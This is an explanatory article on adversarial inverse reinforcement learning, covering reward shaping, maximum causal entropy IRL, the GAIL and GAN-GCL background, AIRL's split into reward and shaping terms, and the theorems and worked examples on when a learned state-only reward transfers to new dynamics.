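# Disentangled rewards in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the disabled-ant transfer experiments

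## What problem was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning built to solve?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning method that infers what a demonstrator is trying to achieve from a record of its behavior. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does and where it ends up, and a second agent can then learn the task by maximizing that score. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the method at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods could produce rewards that explained the demonstrations. The Berkeley group wanted a reward that an agent could still use to learn the task after the environment had changed, for instance after a wall in a maze had moved or a four-legged robot had lost the use of two legs.

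### The parts of a decision problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers usually describe its tasks as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, a reward and dynamics. The dynamics determine the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed.

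Fu and colleagues give a three-state example in an appendix. An agent starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. From A or B, the only move is back to S. The agent earns +1 each time it leaves A, −1 each time it leaves B, and nothing when it leaves S.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may name one action per state or give each action a probability. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes a in the example earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so V(S) = 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.74. Taking b once and then always taking a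 gives Q(S,b) ≈ 2.94, so the advantage of b is −1.8. No policy does better than always taking a, so that policy is optimal.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Suppose the reward is hidden and the only data is a log of an expert going from S to A and back. Behavioral cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state, so here it would learn to take a in S. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward that makes the logged behavior optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the classic reason for this less direct approach: the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

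The two approaches behave differently when the dynamics change. If the actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the cloned policy still takes a and now loses 1 on every round trip. An agent that knows A is worth +1 and B is worth −1 can learn which action now leads where and switch to b, but it has to train again in the changed environment, which the cloned policy does not.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give a more practical example in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers may record expert drivers on a closed test track and then need a car that can handle city streets. Imitation can work well on the track (the source environment), but the transitions differ on the streets (the target environment), so the engineers need the reward there. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Inferring Transferable Rewards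 via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but write that a reward can transfer "in principle". They need this qualification because the log from S, A and B fits many rewards, most of which do not place +1 on A and −1 on B.

### Many policies fit the same demonstrations

Fu and colleagues describe two ambiguities in IRL: many optimal policies can explain a set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain an optimal policy. They address the first by using maximum causal entropy IRL, a framework Brian Ziebart had already developed.

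*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the method step by step. The method describes behavior by features, such as how often the agent visits A. Many policies will match the demonstrator's average feature counts, and the method chooses the one with the greatest causal entropy, meaning the one that acts as randomly as the data allow. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of the agent's action choice at each step, given its current state, and leaves out randomness from the dynamics. A learner that maximized the entropy of whole trajectories would tend to favor actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes.

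The solution has a fixed form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a′) and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The sum runs over the actions a′ available in s, and s′ is the next state. The probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s,a). Here Q and V are "soft" versions of the quantities above, which include a bonus for randomness as well as the reward. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, the soft Q of action a exceeds that of b by 1.8, so the agent takes a with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or about 86 percent. Each reward now has exactly one optimal policy. An occasional trip to B is also now unlikely rather than impossible, which matters because people make mistakes in their demonstrations.

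Econometricians derived the same formula from different assumptions, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the equivalence. In their model, a person always picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a private random shock. If the shocks are suitably scaled, we cannot distinguish this person from one who likes to randomize using only logs of states and actions.

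Real people may not behave in either way. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that human data differ observably from data generated under the usual assumptions of noisy optimality, and that a wrong model of behavior may lead to a wrong reward. This is less of a concern for AIRL's own experiments, where the demonstrator is a policy the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on a known reward.

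### Many rewards fit the same policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the ambiguity about rewards "degeneracy". A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any recorded behavior. As a heuristic, they proposed preferring a reward under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by as much as possible.

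The soft model removes some of this degeneracy without a heuristic. In the three-state example, a zero reward would make the agent choose a and b equally often, but the expert chooses a in 86 percent of cases. Doubling every reward would raise that figure to 97 percent, so the scale of the reward also affects behavior. However, one large family of alternative rewards still fits the expert's behavior equally well.

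Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described that family. Pick any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and replace the reward r with

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding the shaping term does not change the optimal policy. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when the extra factor of γ from discounting makes the two amounts equal. Over an endless run with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) writes the result as Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Gleave and Toyer prove the same for soft-optimal policies,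 whose action probabilities are also unchanged.

Bonuses that do not have this form can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Klassen recalls a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving toward a goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 meters in radius, around its starting point. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted the reward gained by riding toward the goal when the agent rode away again. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the decision process, any change other than adding such a bonus or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best.

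The theorem lets people who design rewards by hand add hints that speed up learning without changing the goal. For IRL, it limits what demonstrations can reveal. Kang shows that, for rewards that depend on state and action, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy under fixed dynamics and a fixed discount if and only if they differ by a shaping term, with Φ(s′) averaged over the possible next states. More data from the same environment cannot distinguish between such rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces and adds a second source of ambiguity, which is that the reward can take any value in situations the expert never enters.

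These rewards all lead to the same behavior in the source environment, so the differences between them do not matter as long as the agent stays there. Skalse and Abate draw a related distinction between using IRL only to imitate a demonstrator and using it to understand one, which requires recovering the demonstrator's true preferences. Transferring a reward to new dynamics has similar requirements.

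### What happens when two actions trade places

Fu and colleagues show the problem with their three-state example, setting γ = 1 for simplicity and choosing the potentials Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. The shaped reward r′ is then 0 + Φ(A) − Φ(S) = +1 for taking a in S and 0 + Φ(B) − Φ(S) = −1 for taking b. It is 1 + Φ(S) − Φ(A) = 0 for leaving A and −1 + Φ(S) − Φ(B) = 0 for leaving B. Shaping has moved each reward one step earlier, from the state that earned it to the action that originally led to that state.

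| State and action | Ground-truth reward r | Shaped reward r′ | Next state before the swap | Next state after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | +1 | A | B |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 | B | A |
| A, return | +1 | 0 | S | S |
| B, return | −1 | 0 | S | S |

Now freeze both rewards, swap the two actions, and add up what each round trip from S earns.

| Round trip that starts with | r before | r′ before | r after | r′ after |
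|---|---|---|---|---|
| action a | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| action b | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Before the swap, r and r′ give the same total for every round trip, and both totals are higher for a. After the swap, the totals differ on every round trip. An agent trained on r switches to b and keeps visiting A, while an agent trained on r′ never stops taking a, which now leads to B. After ten round trips, the second agent has collected +10 under r′ but −10 under the ground truth.

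Setting γ = 1 is slightly awkward because the totals over an endless run are infinite. Klassen lists extra conditions for the undiscounted case, including a final state that every policy eventually reaches, and this loop has no such state. The example still works with γ = 0.9. The shaped rewards in S become +0.9 and −0.9, and after the swap, the agent trained on r′ has an expected total from S of 4.74 under r′ but −4.74 under the ground truth. A soft-optimal agent would do slightly better, since it would enter B on about 86 percent of its trips instead of all of them.

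This failure occurs because r′ computes its shaping term from the old dynamics. The table for r′ has the form r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s), where T gives the next state under the old dynamics, so each action keeps the same shaping value after the swap even though it leads to a different state. Gleave and Toyer state the invariance for all dynamics, provided that the shaping term uses the next state the agent actually reaches. If the shaping term were Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with s′ the state actually reached, action a would receive −1 after the swap for landing in B, and the agent would switch to b.

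In the extreme case, inverse reinforcement learning can return a shaped reward that carries no more information than the policy behavioral cloning would have copied. If Φ is the soft value function V, the shaped reward becomes the soft advantage, which equals log π(a|s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. A new agent trained on that reward in any environment with the same states and actions has a soft value of zero in every state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Its optimal policy is therefore π again, whatever the dynamics.

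Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out such a reward. If the expert also performs after the swap and mostly takes b, r′ no longer fits, since it predicts a. Villin and colleagues cite several proofs that two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to settle the ambiguity. In November 2026, they introduced a method for choosing the dynamics in which to request demonstrations. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. AIRL has demonstrations from only one environment, so it makes up for the missing information by restricting the form of the learned reward.

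### The definition of a disentangled reward

Fu and colleagues call the kind of reward they are after "disentangled". Let r be the ground-truth reward and 𝒯 a set of dynamics. A learned reward r′ is disentangled with respect to r and 𝒯 if, under every dynamics T in 𝒯, both rewards have the same optimal policy:

π*_{r′,T}(a|s) = π*_{r,T}(a|s) for all states s and actions a.

For soft-optimal policies this amounts to Q*_{r′,T}(s,a) = Q*_{r,T}(s,a) − f(s), where f can be any function of the state. The learned reward can therefore give the wrong value for a state, but it must give the correct differences in value between actions in that state.

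A reward is disentangled only relative to a set of dynamics, 𝒯. In the three-state example, the action-based reward r′ meets the definition if 𝒯 contains only the original dynamics, but fails if 𝒯 also contains the swapped dynamics. A reward of 5 in S, 6 in A and 4 in B meets it in both cases because it differs from the ground truth by a constant.

The definition is also all-or-nothing. A reward fails if its optimal policy differs in a single state, however little value is lost, and Fu and colleagues left a version that allows for near-optimal policies to future work. Villin and colleagues use a graded measure of this sort. For each of the available dynamics, they take the best ground-truth value any policy can reach and subtract the value reached by the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. They report the largest gap, which is zero for a perfectly disentangled reward.

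## How does AIRL separate a reward from a shaping term?

AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. The reward is one part of the classifier's formula. Most of this design comes from two earlier methods. The idea of training the policy and classifier against each other comes from GAIL, and the idea of including a reward in the classifier's formula comes from GAN-GCL.

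### The training game in GAIL

Many IRL algorithms had to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjusted the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning is equivalent to searching for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the aim is only to imitate the expert, an algorithm can match these frequencies directly, without first working out a reward.

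GAIL does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real data. GAIL's generator is the policy. Its discriminator D takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Ho and Ermon let high values stand for the learner. AIRL reversed this, and the formulas below all follow AIRL, so D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. Training moves the discriminator's parameters to increase

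E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))]

and the policy's parameters to decrease it. Each round samples trajectories from the current policy, takes a gradient step on D, and then takes a policy step with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at once. The policy earns −log(1 − D) at each step, which is larger where D is higher.

Let p_E(s,a) and p_π(s,a) be the frequencies of a state-action pair in the expert's and the learner's data. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

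D(s,a) = p_E(s,a) / (p_E(s,a) + p_π(s,a)).

Once the policy matches the expert, this equals 1/2 everywhere, and no classifier can do better than guess.

GAIL's discriminator is a neural network with no restriction on its form, and its output mixes the expert's preferences with the learner's current behavior. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) wrote in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that GAIL's cost function (a reward with the sign flipped) "remains implicit within the discriminator and cannot be recovered". GAIL therefore keeps only the policy.

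### Judging whole trajectories

A GAN for images has to estimate both densities in the formula for the best discriminator. A policy, however, assigns a probability to each action, so a program can simply look up how likely the learner was to act as it did. Finn and colleagues proposed to fill in this known number and learn only the other one. Their discriminator judges a whole trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions in one run:

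D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)).

Here π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy, and f(τ) is a learned total score. The original formula uses a cost and a separate normalizing constant, which f absorbs here. Under the maximum entropy model, the expert produces a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so in a perfect discriminator, f equals that total reward plus a constant, regardless of the policy it was trained against. In GAIL, the best discriminator changes whenever the policy does.

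Finn and colleagues proved that this GAN solves the same problem as maximum entropy IRL. The gradient of the discriminator's loss equals the gradient of the IRL objective, and the policy's loss equals expected cost minus entropy, up to a constant. Nor does the method need a model of the dynamics. The probability of a trajectory includes a factor for each transition in the environment, but Kang shows that these factors appear in both the expert's and the learner's densities and cancel. What remains is

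log [D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))] = Σ [f(s,a) − log π(a|s)] + constant,

where the sum runs over the steps of the trajectory.

The 2016 work was purely theoretical. Fu and colleagues ran the first experiments with its method, which they called GAN-GCL, and the method performed poorly. With 50 demonstrations of an undamaged simulated ant running, GAN-GCL's policy scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. On a two-legged "half-cheetah", it scored −671, compared with 1,643 for GAIL.

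Fu and colleagues blame the high variance of working with full trajectories. The total score is a sum over steps, so exp f(τ) is a product, and small errors compound. If exp f is 10 percent too high at each of 100 steps, the product is too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The method estimates the gradient by weighting each sampled trajectory by exp f(τ) divided by its probability under the sampling policy, so a few trajectories with huge weights can dominate the estimate. Finn and colleagues had already warned that the variance can be very high when the policy rarely produces some high-reward trajectories, and suggested adding the demonstrations to the samples to reduce it.

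Classifying whole trajectories also leaves the discriminator with few training examples. If each demonstration lasts 1,000 steps, 50 demonstrations give a single-step discriminator 50,000 positive examples but a trajectory discriminator only 50. Fu and colleagues found that the trajectory discriminator "easily overfits" and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

### Judging one step at a time

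AIRL keeps the GAN-GCL formula but applies it to single steps:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

AIRL takes one term, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), from the sum above and treats it as the log-odds of a single step. This does not follow from the trajectory version by the ordinary rules of probability. As Kang explains, the true odds for an isolated step would have to account for every history that could have led to it. Two properties justify the shortcut.

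The first concerns the policy, which AIRL trains on the signal log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)), the two denominators cancel:

log D − log(1 − D) = log exp f(s,a) − log π(a|s) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

Averaged over the policy's own actions, −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy. The policy thus faces the entropy-regularized problem that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes the expert solved, with f in place of the reward. Gleave and Toyer point out that the signal is the sum of two standard GAN objectives, log D and −log(1 − D), the second of which is GAIL's. (The background section of the AIRL paper prints the trajectory version of the signal with the opposite sign, but the algorithm and the proofs use the sign given here.)

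The second property is that the discriminator's gradient raises f on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's, as the IRL gradient does for the reward. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two updates correspond when there is no discounting, the environment is deterministic, and f is already the soft advantage of some reward for which the policy is optimal. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) gives a version of the proof without assuming determinism. Nothing guarantees that f is a soft advantage during training, so Gleave and Toyer treat the result as a reason AIRL often works rather than a proof that it converges.

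### At the optimum, f is the expert's advantage

To find what f converges to, set AIRL's formula equal to the best possible discriminator. Each frequency is the product of how often a policy visits the state and how often it then takes the action, so p_E(s,a) = p_E(s) π_E(a|s), and likewise for the learner. Solving for f gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [p_E(s) / p_π(s)].

When the learner's policy equals the expert's, both visit every state equally often and the last term is zero. D is then 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL, but f is not constant. It equals log π_E(a|s), and because a soft-optimal expert acts with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

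f*(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a).

The asterisks mark values at the optimum. The derivation works only if the expert gives every action a nonzero probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The documentation of the open-source library `imitation` states that the expert policy must be stochastic for this reason.

A small example shows what this f contains. There are two states, X and Y, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. It earns 0 for a step that begins in X and 1 for a step that begins in Y, whatever it does, and γ is 0.9. The soft values must satisfy

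V(X) = log(exp(0.9 V(X)) + exp(0.9 V(Y))) and V(Y) = V(X) + 1.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(X) = 10 log(1 + e^0.9) ≈ 12.41, so V(Y) ≈ 13.41. In X, the advantage of moving is 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 ≈ −0.34 and that of staying is 0.9 × 12.41 − 12.41 ≈ −1.24. The exponentials of these numbers are 0.71 and 0.29, so the expert moves from X to Y 71 percent of the time. In Y, the two values are swapped, with −0.34 for staying and −1.24 for moving.

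The advantage takes the same pair of values in both states, although only one gives a reward. It ranks the actions within a state but does not show which state gives the reward. Fu and colleagues call it a heavily "entangled" reward because it scores each action by what the optimal policy would do in the training environment. Training on the advantage reproduces the expert's action probabilities under any dynamics. If "stay" and "move" swapped effects here, the agent would therefore spend 71 percent of its time in X, which gives no reward.

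### Dividing f into g and h

Making f depend on the state alone would stop it from encoding the expert's actions, but it would also keep the game from reaching its optimum. At the optimum, f must be −0.34 for one action in state X and −1.24 for the other, and a function of the state alone gives both actions the same value. Gleave and Toyer point out more generally that f must depend on the action or the next state even when the true reward does not.

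AIRL therefore builds f from two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the candidate reward, and γh(s′) − h(s) has exactly the form of a shaping term, with h as the potential. This f goes into the single-step discriminator unchanged. In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the advantage has the same form:

A*(s,a) = r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

Setting g = r and h = V* therefore gives the f required at the optimum. The August 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still describes g as the intrinsic reward and h as absorbing the value that depends on the dynamics.

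In the example, the form of f forces this division. Two actions in the same state share g(s) and h(s), so their values of f can differ only through γh(s′). In X, f is 0.9 higher for moving than for staying, so 0.9 × (h(Y) − h(X)) = 0.9, and h must be 1 higher in Y than in X. The steps that stay in place then give g(X) − 0.1 h(X) = −1.24 and g(Y) − 0.1 h(Y) = −0.34. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives g(Y) − g(X) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the true difference in reward.

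Only a constant remains undetermined. With h(X) = 12.41, g is 0 in X and 1 in Y, as in the table below. With h(X) = 0, g is −1.24 in X and −0.24 in Y, and f is the same on every step. Kang gives the general rule that adding c to h adds (1 − γ)c to g. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. The last column shows D for the same f when the learner still picks its actions at random.

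| Step | g(s) | γh(s′) − h(s) | f | Expert's π(a∣s) | D, learner matches expert | D, learner acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0 | −1.24 | −1.24 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| X, move to Y | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Y, stay | 1 | −1.34 | −0.34 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Y, move to X | 1 | −2.24 | −1.24 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The random learner moves from X to Y with probability π(a|s) = 0.5, so D = 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.5) ≈ 0.59. The training signal for this move is log 0.59 − log 0.41 ≈ 0.35, which equals f − log π = −0.34 + 0.69. The signal for staying in X is −0.55, so the policy shifts toward moving. Once the policy matches the expert, the signal is zero on every step.

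The calculation requires g to depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues first write the more general g(s,a), which they also use in some experiments, but this version doesn't give a unique answer. Kang shows that for any h, some g(s,a) produces the required f. In the example, h could be zero everywhere and g could be the whole advantage, which would bring back the entangled reward. Even with a state-only g, the answer is unique only if the environment links its states closely enough, a condition called decomposability. The proof that g equals the true reward up to a constant relies on this condition.

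### The training loop

Fu and colleagues' Algorithm 1 puts these parts together.

1. Collect trajectories from the expert. They contain states and actions but no rewards.
2. Initialize the policy π and the functions g and h, which together with π define the discriminator.
3. Run the current policy in the source environment and record its trajectories.
4. Train the discriminator by binary logistic regression, with expert steps labeled 1 and policy steps labeled 0. Only g and h change. The program computes π(a|s) from the current policy and treats it as a fixed number.
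5. Score the policy's steps with log D − log(1 − D).
6. Improve the policy on these scores with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Fu and colleagues used TRPO for the simulated robots and soft value iteration, which solves the problem exactly, for small tables of states.
7. Return to step 3 and repeat for a set number of rounds.

AIRL improves the policy and the discriminator together, so it does not have to fully solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. The policy step can use an existing algorithm unchanged, since the discriminator affects that step only through its scores.

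Implementations differ in how they handle the −log π part of the score. In the imitation library, the discriminator uses f − log π, but the policy receives only f as its reward. The library leaves the entropy bonus to the settings of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and its pole-balancing example sets the bonus to zero. The policy in that example therefore maximizes f alone, whereas the policy in the derivation maximizes f plus an entropy term.

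After the last round, only g is transferred to the target environment, where it is frozen and used as the reward to train a new policy. The old policy solves the old environment, and the discriminator's log-odds are near zero everywhere if training succeeded, so neither is useful as a reward. The function h is also discarded, because it estimates how valuable each state was under the old dynamics. The library makes the same division. One property returns the full f for training, and another returns the underlying network without the shaping for testing.

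In theory, discarding h is optional. The term γh(s′) − h(s) uses the state the agent actually reaches, so adding it to g when training in the target environment would not change the optimal policy, provided γ is the same and the horizon is infinite. The function h matters mainly during training in the source environment, where it accounts for the values so that g does not have to. Keeping it afterward could still make learning harder, because it reflects which states were good in the source environment. In a maze whose wall has moved, for instance, it could steer the agent toward the blocked passage.

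### Where the derivation fails

Everything above assumes that AIRL's adversarial training has converged to the global optimum, but Gleave and Toyer stress that nothing guarantees this. Kang adds that g and h must also be flexible enough to represent the best discriminator. If the policy has not yet matched the expert, f still contains the extra term log [p_E(s) / p_π(s)] from the derivation. This term depends only on the state, so restricting g to the state does not keep it out.

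In the two-state example, the expert spends 71 percent of a long run in Y and a random learner spends 50 percent. A perfect discriminator trained against that learner would have a g of about −0.55 in X and 1.35 in Y. That is a gap of 1.90, while the true rewards differ by 1. An agent trained on this g would choose Y about 85 percent of the time instead of 71. The error happens to favor the right state here, but it reflects how often the learner visited each state rather than what the expert wanted.

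Discounting is a smaller mismatch between theory and practice. The proofs connecting the discriminator's gradient to IRL assume γ = 1, but Gleave and Toyer note that researchers routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems.

Random transitions cause a more basic problem, because the advantage depends on the average outcome of an action, while f is computed from only the outcome that occurred. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing f in stochastic environments as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. Their proof that AIRL recovers the reward covers only deterministic environments.

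Suppose that each action in the example has the other action's result one time in five. The soft advantage of trying to move from X to Y is now −0.46. With g and h at their correct values, f is −0.28 when the move succeeds and −1.18 when it fails. The weighted average of these equals the soft advantage, but D is 0.54 after a success and 0.33 after a failure, even though the learner behaves exactly like the expert. The best discriminator would give 1/2 in both cases, so further training pulls g and h away from the correct values. No other choice of g and h can fix this fully, because the agent can now get from X to Y by trying to move or by trying to stay. f is the same for both, but the best discriminator would need f to be −0.46 for the first and −1.00 for the second.

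The 2024 work on dynamic information in reward shaping replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned dynamics model. According to Kang's June 2026 analysis, this removes the mismatch except for errors in the model, but does not by itself make the split between g and h unique.

Other researchers have stopped separating the reward from the shaping term because doing so requires next-state data. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) uses the plain f(s,a), on the grounds that many offline or partially observable problems lack a faithful simulator to supply s′. This makes AIRL usable in more settings, but at the optimum the learned function is again the expert's advantage.

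## When does a state-only reward carry over to new dynamics?

After training, AIRL keeps only g, on the assumption that it equals the ground-truth reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues support this with three theorems. Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which a state-only reward learned in one environment is valid in all others. Theorem 5.2 is a converse, and Theorem C.1 applies the same reasoning to AIRL's g and h.

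| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | The ground-truth reward r(s) and the learned reward r′(s) depend only on the state. Both have the same soft-optimal policy in the source environment. The source dynamics meet the decomposability condition. | r′ is disentangled with respect to r and all dynamics. |
| 5.2 | r(s) depends only on the state. r′(s,a,s′) is disentangled with respect to r and all dynamics. | r′ depends only on the state. |
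| C.1 | r, g and h depend only on the state. The source dynamics are deterministic and meet the decomposability condition. Training has reached the optimal f. | g equals r plus a constant, and h equals V* plus a constant. |

Theorems 5.1 and C.1 require a soft-optimal expert because its action probabilities reveal how large the rewards are. In the earlier example with states X and Y, an expert that always went to Y and stayed there would behave the same way whether the reward in Y was 1 or 100. The learned reward must also reproduce the expert's policy exactly in every state, including states the expert rarely visits.

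The undetermined constant doesn't change which behavior is optimal if runs never end or all have the same length. If the agent can end a run early, a positive constant encourages it to continue, and a negative one encourages it to stop.

Fu and colleagues prove Theorem 5.2 with a three-state example in which two actions swap effects. For rewards of the form r′(s,a), a shorter argument covers every case. Under dynamics where all the actions in a state have the same effect, an expert with a state-only true reward is indifferent between them, so r′ must give them all the same score. However, the theorem fails for rewards that can also depend on the next state. Adding a shaping term based on the state the agent reaches keeps r disentangled for all dynamics but makes it no longer state-only.

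Skalse and Abate show how much Theorem 5.1 depends on restricting the form of the reward. If the learned reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, even a perfect fit in the source environment gives no guarantee in a target whose dynamics differ in a single state. On their scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case distance between two rewards that fit the same demonstrations is then 1. The same is true if only the discount factor changes, unless the actions have no effect.

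A slight change in dynamics can matter a lot. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for landing in the first and subtracting 1,000 for landing in the second leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the first state's probability rises to 51% in the target environment, the same changes add 20 to the expected reward each time the agent takes the action. Changes larger than 1,000 would distort the reward proportionally more.

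### The proof of Theorem 5.1

The proof compares the soft values of the two rewards in the source environment. Both rewards give the same policy there, so their action values differ only by some function f of the state: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − f(s). The state values differ by the same amount, which gives V′(s) = V(s) − f(s). Since r′(s) = Q′(s,a) − γE[V′(s′)|s,a], substituting both expressions yields

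r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)|s,a] − f(s).

This equation must hold for every state and every action. Only the expectation involves the action, so the expected value of f at the next state must be the same for every action available in s. Any f that meets this condition gives another reward that fits the expert perfectly. If only constant functions meet it, then f equals some number c, and r′(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. This reward differs from the ground truth only by a constant, so it has the same optimal policies under any dynamics.

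In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so the expected value of f is its value in that state. All the states the agent can reach in one step from s must therefore have the same f. The decomposability condition extends this equality to the whole environment. Fu and colleagues call two states "1-step linked" if some state can lead to either of them in one step with positive probability. Two states are also linked if a chain of 1-step links connects them. The dynamics meet the condition if every state is linked to every other, and f must then be constant because linked states have the same f.

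Theorem C.1 follows in the same way. At AIRL's optimum, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) equals r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s) on every transition. For a given s, h − V* must therefore take the same value at every possible next state s′. Because the links connect all states, h − V* is constant across them, so g − r is constant too.

Kang points out that this definition requires a state to have a predecessor, since states are linked by sharing one. A state that no other state leads to, such as a starting position the agent leaves and never re-enters, therefore cannot be linked to anything. Its reward can take any value without affecting the expert's behavior, which becomes a problem if the target environment lets the agent return there. If the links divide the states into separate groups, f can take a different constant value in each.

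Fu and colleagues say that all their experimental environments meet the condition. They add that an ergodic environment, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, can be made to meet it by letting the agent stay put in every state, because each state is then linked to all its successors. Their three-state example does not meet the condition, since S never shares a predecessor with A or B.

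### A chessboard with two sets of squares

Some states are not linked if, for example, an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Every move takes the agent to a square of the other color, so two squares can share a predecessor only if they have the same color. No black square is therefore ever linked to a white one.

Let γ = 0.9, and let f be 1 on white squares and 0 on black squares. Every square's successors all have the same f, as the proof requires. The rival reward adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 on black squares and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 on white squares. On the original board, an agent that starts on black gains 0.9 and then loses 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The total change is 0 for every route that starts on black and −1 for every route that starts on white, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

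Now suppose the target environment lets the agent stand still. The ground-truth reward is 1 for each step on a white goal square and 0 elsewhere.

| Square | Ground truth per step | Rival reward per step | Ground truth for standing there forever | Rival reward for standing there forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (white) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Other white squares | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Black squares | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |

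An agent that maximizes the rival reward will stop on a black square and never go to the goal, even though that reward fitted the demonstrations without error. The rival reward still works under any target dynamics where every move changes the color, for instance if "up" and "down" trade places. By the definition, it is disentangled for that set of dynamics but not for all dynamics.

Letting the agent stand still on just one square of the source board would remove the ambiguity, because that square and its neighbors would then share a predecessor, which would link the two colors. Many grid simulations already allow this by leaving the agent in place when it walks into a wall.

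Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe the general pattern in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The condition fails if there are two sets of states, neither containing every state, such that the agent is in the first set now exactly when it will be in the second at the next step. Adding a reward in the first set and taking it back in the second then changes nothing. On the chessboard, the two sets are the black and the white squares.

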